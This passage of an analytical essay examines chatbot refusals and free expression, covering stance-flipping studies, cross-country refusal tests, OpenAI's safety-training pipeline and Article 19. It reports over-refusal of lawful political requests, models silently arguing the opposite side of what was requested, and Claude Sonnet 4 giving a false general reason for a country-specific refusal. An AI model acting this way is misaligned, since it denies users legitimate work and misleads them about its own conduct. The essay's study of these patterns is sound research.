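In the companion chapter, *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025) measured contrary answers, which the main study did not report separately. To avoid having researchers pick the topics, they sampled 50 headlines from 30 US news sources in June 2025 and used language models to turn the headlines into 264 opinion questions. They asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to answer each question both yes and no, and to write a social media post for each side.

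No model refused outright. Direct answers matched the requested side more than 90 percent of the time, but posts were less reliable. When Greene and Shapiro asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued "yes" in 22 percent of cases. When they asked for "yes", GPT-4o argued "no" in 11 percent of cases and DeepSeek in 13 percent. Gemini and Grok argued the opposite side in at most 6 percent of cases.

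GPT-4o also sorted the posts into "yes" and "no", and agreed with human coders 89 percent of the time. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain the wide gap between Gemini's 3 percent and GPT-4o's 22 percent.

It is harder to tell why the models switched. Some cases look like company or state policy, such as DeepSeek's defence of China when the researchers wanted a post saying that Chinese supplies to Iran were destabilising the Middle East. Others look like mistakes or common sense, such as DeepSeek's defence of safety when it should have argued that event organisers need not always put attendees' safety first. On four of the five free speech questions, GPT-4o would not argue against free speech. The instructions were also easy to get wrong, because the model had to find arguments for an answer and then write a post that did not directly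 answer the question.

Greene and Shapiro worry that users may not notice the switch, since the model does not announce it. But a user who asked for a post against public broadcasting and received one in favour would surely notice. The Future of Free Speech has described the finding in different ways. Its press release, *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025), called stance-flipping "common" and cited the 22 percent. Its page for the report described "modest evidence of some soft moderation". The second description fits the data better, because 22 percent was the highest rate and applied to two of the four models.

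### Withholding information and declining to draft

Mchangama's argument is about the right to receive information, so it matters what the chatbots withheld. In the 2025 study, the six models from American and French companies answered all 144 prompts asking for arguments. The published percentages imply that they refused about 42 of the 240 requests for posts. A user could have learned from any of the six why people blame Europe's colonial past for present-day poverty, or why others reject that view, but could not always get a finished post.

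Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama could reply that, as they wrote in 2024, the right to seek and receive information covers the text that an AI generates. A Facebook post would then itself be information, and refusing to write it would withhold something from the user. This is partly true. A teacher might want a sample post to show a class how campaigners write, and a list of arguments would be less useful.

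But this reply is too broad. If any text a chatbot could write counts as information, refusing to write a birthday poem also restricts the right to receive information. The authors also object that such refusals limit users' autonomy and can exclude people whose opinions a company finds unacceptable. This objection concerns expression and fits the one-sided refusals of 2024 well. A chatbot that drafts posts for only one side of the abortion debate gives that side free campaign help, whether or not anybody lacks information.

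The perfect scores on prompts for arguments may also make access to information look better than it is. In the 2024 study, Pi's answer about transgender women in sport had 55 words on the requested arguments and 92 rebutting them. The authors counted this as meeting the request, but a user could still get a poor account of one side. Neither study included plain factual questions like the one about Lenny Bruce, where a refusal would restrict information most directly.

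The two Chinese models did refuse some prompts that asked for arguments. DeepSeek refused about a fifth and Qwen3 a quarter, all on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs. These refusals are the clearest restriction on receiving information in either study. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues attribute the two models' low ranking to the Chinese state's control of AI content, so the refusals support the case against government censorship more than the case against vague company rules about harm.

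### The same request about different governments

The Oversight Board used a tighter design when it tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It kept the wording of each request the same, changed only the country and the leader or institution concerned, and made every request five times. Five of the places it chose enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

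Two of the seven requests, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, were for political criticism. The models refused 14 percent of these for the permissive places and 34 percent for the restrictive ones. They generally refused flyers more often than limericks. Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the widest gaps, refusing 16 percent for permissive places and 59 percent for restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group.

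Given the same request five times, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against Japan's then prime minister three times. A study that tried the request only once, as was the practice in both of the think tank's studies, could have recorded either result.

Local law does not explain the whole pattern. Taiwan protects free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, and both Claude models were far more reluctant to criticise its authorities than those of the other permissive places. The Board's figures for some individual models are also inconsistent. According to its text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused a flyer or limerick, but one of its tables lists the model's refusal rate for Taiwan as 25 percent. The difference between the two groups of countries is more reliable than the rates for Gemini, GPT or DeepSeek.

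Flyers and limericks are drafting requests, but three other requests were closer to requests for information. They asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether an authority had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it and whether the user should support it. The models refused 41 percent of these requests for each group of countries, but the Board counted balanced answers without a yes or no as refusals, even though such answers may inform the user well. When the models gave an opinion, they more often advised against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger to protesters. That advice may be sensible for someone in Bangkok, but the Board sent its requests from Australia.

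Users also received false reasons for refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against Turkey's president and said this applied to "any political figure, regardless of country", although it never refused one against Trump or King Charles. The Oversight Board warns that a model's account of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. A confident false explanation may harm the right to receive information more than a bare refusal does, because it leads users to believe in a neutral rule that does not exist.

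All these studies used English, and the language of a question can change the facts a chatbot gives. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes research published in Nature in May 2026 in which scholars asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that the answer depends on how one defines democracy. ChatGPT answered both times, so a count of refusals would not have shown the difference.

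## What the proposal would mean for safety tuning

A company could rewrite its usage policy to satisfy Article 19 and still have a chatbot that refuses as often as before. The model learns what to refuse from example answers and scores, so the company would have to apply the new standard to those too.

### From a written category to a refusal

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trains its reasoning models to follow safety rules. Every sensitive prompt belongs to a category, such as "Illicit Wrongdoing", "Erotic" or "Privacy", and each category has a written specification that separates safe outputs from unsafe ones. The specification becomes behaviour in three steps:

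1. Engineers attach the specification to a prompt and have a reasoning model consult it and write an answer. Another model, the judge, discards answers that break the specification. The engineers then remove the specification from the prompt and train the new model on the remaining examples, so it learns to apply rules it can no longer see.
2. The new model answers more prompts, and scoring models rate the answers. Training turns the ratings into a reward and makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
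3. Once the model is in use, separate filters may block a request or an answer that the model itself would have let through.

Companies have also paid people to do the rating. These reviewers see two answers to the same prompt and rank them (El Touny 2026, *Silenced by Design*). Anthropic's "constitutional" method replaces many of these rankings with a model's judgment. A copy of the model criticises each draft answer against a principle drawn at random from a list, and the model revises the draft. Later, a model picks which of two answers better fits a randomly drawn principle. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues 2025) points out that a model told to "minimize harm" may count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well, and may switch between the two unpredictably.

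Every step can introduce over-refusal. If a specification bans "hateful" content without defining it, the judge has to determine whether a post opposing the inclusion of transgender women in women's sport is hateful. If the judge labels it hateful, the example answer becomes a refusal, the reward reinforces that refusal, and the model may also refuse requests that merely look similar.

OpenAI's older training made this worse by treating every request as either safe or unsafe, so the model either complied fully or refused, mostly based on the intent it inferred from the prompt. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two versions of a technical question about igniting a material common in fireworks. It answered the neutral version with full figures and refused the more sinister-sounding one, though the information requested was the same. For a subject like virology,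 the people writing the rules had to choose between a blanket refusal and the risk of releasing dangerous details.

Filters are harder to study because users may not know that one exists. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a magazine article and a think tank report about the use of AI in the war on Gaza. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content" with no explanation of who had blocked it or why. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material. This is one user's experience, but it fits Mchangama's argument better than most refused requests for Facebook posts do, because El Touny was seeking information from published sources.

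### What outsiders cannot see

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues complain that companies rarely disclose who their raters are, what instructions they receive or how consistently they follow them. They argue that outsiders need this information and the training data to tell whether a restriction reflects a real safety concern, an ideological position or an accident of training.

They accept that companies have commercial reasons for secrecy and that details about safeguards can help people evade them. The security reason is strong for weapons but weak for politics, since publishing a company's rating instructions for posts about abortion or immigration would not help anyone build a weapon. Those instructions would also explain more about refusals than a list of training sources would, because the people who write them decide what counts as a harmful answer.

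### Partial answers instead of refusals

The method that Yuan and colleagues propose, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rates the answer and puts less weight on guessing what the user intends. One scoring model gives the answer a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score *h* between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little, even though it is safe. The model therefore gets the most reward by answering as far as the specification allows, or by explaining why it cannot answer and offering something useful instead.

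OpenAI also changed its rule on illicit behaviour, which used to depend on whether the user seemed to be seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing and now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier to cause. A model may now describe in general terms how car thieves work, but may not give a usable procedure. The new rule is close to Article 19's necessity requirement, since it withholds the dangerous details but still lets the model discuss the subject.

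The researchers compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use. In a controlled experiment, the new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and kept safety about the same for other requests. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous prompts, and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared o3 with GPT-5 on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 percent of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85 percent of o3's. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56 percent of comparisons and o3's more helpful in 32 percent.

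These results are weak evidence about political speech. More than half of the 9,000 prompts concerned illicit behaviour, and the rest covered subjects such as erotic content, hate speech and private data. In the think tank's own test a few weeks later, GPT-5 still declined about a third of the requests for Facebook posts.

OpenAI's formula suggests why a better method may not help much if the rule stays vague. In an example with invented numbers, a user asks for a post arguing that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, and a vague misinformation rule leads the scoring model to rate the post borderline, with *s* = 0.5. Even a perfect post, with *h* = 1, scores 0.5. A balanced overview that the user did not ask for might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, and score 0.6, so the model learns to write the overview. If the rule clearly permits the post, the post scores 1 and the model learns to write it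 instead. Under a vague rule, this training may therefore replace flat refusals with the polite substitutes that The Future of Free Speech calls soft moderation.

Other companies have described similar aims in less detail. Google worked on instruction following to reduce refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 answered ambiguous requests with high-level information more often than its predecessor did. Meta's reported fall in refusals on debated topics is still the clearest figure. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues welcome these efforts but want companies to name the topics they test and explain how they weigh expression against harm.

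### How close the behaviour documents come

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, is closer to Article 19 than the usage policies that the think tank audited. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to users' freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explained that a small set of hard rules binds everyone, while users and developers can change defaults such as tone or point of view. OpenAI uses hard rules to limit intellectual freedom only where it believes them "necessary" for the broad range of people who use its models.

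The document helps with legality because it is public and pairs many principles with examples of good and bad answers. Outsiders can use it to judge whether a refusal is intended or a mistake. But OpenAI does not include every internal policy distinction, so the specifications used in training may contain distinctions that users never see. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

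Legitimacy is a bigger problem. Most of the hard rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) concern catastrophic risks, physical harm or breaches of the law, which Article 19 could accommodate. However, the document also lists the goal of protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". Article 19 allows restrictions on speech to protect other people's reputations, but not to protect the reputation of the company imposing them. OpenAI does not intend its goals as direct instructions to the model, but it wants the model to use them to resolve ambiguities in the rules. The rules are often ambiguous about lawful but controversial requests.

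Anthropic borrowed from human rights texts more directly. One principle in its 2023 constitution was to prefer the answer that most encouraged "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", a paraphrase of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and another covered freedom of opinion and expression. But the constitution listed these principles beside others that favoured caution, and it left out the part Mchangama most wants companies to adopt, the three-part test for deciding when limiting expression is justified.

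### Whether a model could apply the test

To study how models interpret principles of this kind, he and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution into rules and asked five open-weight models whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring answers to recognise a right to equality and protection against discrimination, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.

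Some of that disagreement probably comes from rules that did not fit the conversation. For example, it is unclear whether a cake recipe "clearly recognises" a right to equality, and constitutional training does not normally check whether a rule applies before using it. The models were also much weaker than today's best. Still, the researchers found that models usually interpret rules broadly, and a ban on harmful content covers more lawful speech when interpreted that way.

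In a study by He and colleagues, a rule that an answer must "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion was reworded to forbid content that violates those freedoms. One model applied both versions using twelve methods of interpretation adapted from law. With the new wording, disagreement between the methods fell from 0.317 to 0.051, on a scale where zero means none. But the new rule requires less. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a religion may break a duty to respect religious freedom, but its refusal contains nothing that violates that freedom. The researchers acknowledge that more consistent readings need not match what a rule's writers meant.

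Article 19 would be harder to apply than any of these rules, because whether a restriction is necessary depends on facts outside the conversation. A court can hear evidence about who is speaking, what harm is likely and which milder measures would work, but a model has to answer within seconds. As OpenAI notes, it also rarely has information about the user's full situation, what will happen to the text or what other safeguards exist.

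Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, reach a related conclusion about testing models. They assess how severe a harm would be, how many people it would affect, how likely it is and whether anyone could repair it. Whether a harm can be repaired depends on who uses the model, since a newspaper has editors who can correct an article and a lone user may not. Their test case for political journalism is Donald Trump's false claim that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets. A model could harm access to information by repeating the claim as true, leaving it out, or denying it without evidence, and counting refusals would not reliably catch any of these.

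Article 19 therefore cannot replace harm categories inside the model, but a company could use it to decide which categories to keep and how to word them. The company would do the legal reasoning in advance, with time to gather evidence, and give the model the result. According to the think tank, Anthropic's usage policy in 2025 banned "false or misleading information related to medical, health or science issues". Under Article 19, the company would have to name the harm, such as readers refusing a vaccine or taking a dangerous dose, and limit the ban to content likely to cause it. The training examples would show the model adding context before resorting to refusal. Raters would give full safety scores to lawful posts on both sides of a debate, and testers would look for requests that the model fulfilled for only one side.

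Narrowing a category of refused requests would reduce safety only slightly where the category mainly prevented offence. It would be riskier where the category protected against misuse that the company had not foreseen, which is one reason companies write broad rules.

### Where safety advocates would want more

Mchangama and safety advocates agree about child abuse material, weapons manuals and malware. They are more likely to disagree about information that is useful to most people but that a few could use to cause harm. GPT-5 did not give the ignition figures that o3 had supplied, and instead referred professionals to the safety standards and the manufacturer's data. Yuan and colleagues count this as a success. It is one if the user is planning an attack, but a licensed fireworks technician loses a lawful and convenient answer. The case for withholding the figures under Article 19 is weaker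 if they are in any product manual and stronger if the model would assemble scattered details into a working plan.

Self-harm is a harder case because the person asking is also the person at risk. The parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide. According to Stanger and Schneier, the company answered that the parents' claims would restrain protected speech, that it offered ChatGPT "as is", and that the boy had circumvented its guardrails.

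In the Character.AI case, the boy had talked with the company's chatbot for months before he killed himself. The think tank's method could not have measured any harm from long conversations, because its researchers ended every conversation after one answer. A chatbot that responds well to a first message about despair may still respond badly after months of such messages.

The free speech objection to liability is that it encourages refusals. El Touny argues that companies facing large damages will find it safer to block a subject than to discuss it, and that smaller firms have the most to fear. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all also fails people who want help and students writing about Sylvia Plath. This is a good objection to banning the topic, but not to a rule against supplying suicide methods or encouraging suicide. Article 19 would allow such a rule to protect health.

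Age makes the choice of rules harder. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Different rules for teenagers are easy to defend as proportionate if the company knows which users are teenagers. If it guesses, it will treat some adults as children. If it demands proof of age, users lose the privacy to ask about sex, religion or politics. El Touny suggests asking users whether they are 18. This is less intrusive than a refusal, but a child can get past it with one click.

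Safety advocates worry about the volume of mass-produced persuasion, since each message may be harmless by itself. Stanger and Schneier argue that the usual remedy for bad speech, more speech, assumes that speaking takes effort and attention is plentiful. A system that writes millions of tailored political messages an hour makes speaking easy and attention scarce. They want the law to require disclosure when political communication is machine-generated. Mchangama's position allows this, and the necessity requirement favours disclosure over refusing to write the posts. Limiting how many messages one account can generate would also address the volume directly and still let an ordinary user ask for a single post.

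In July 2025 Grok published posts praising Hitler, an example of what can go wrong at a company with few rules. xAI blamed a code update independent of the model. Three months later Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked Grok first for free-speech culture in a chapter that does not discuss the episode. They could reply that their case for looser rules concerns private answers to a user's own request, while these posts were public. And if xAI's explanation is correct, permissive training did not cause the posts. But xAI had no rule on hate speech when the think tank collected companies' policies in May and June 2025. A rule would not have prevented a faulty update, but it would have given engineers a standard to test the update against before release.
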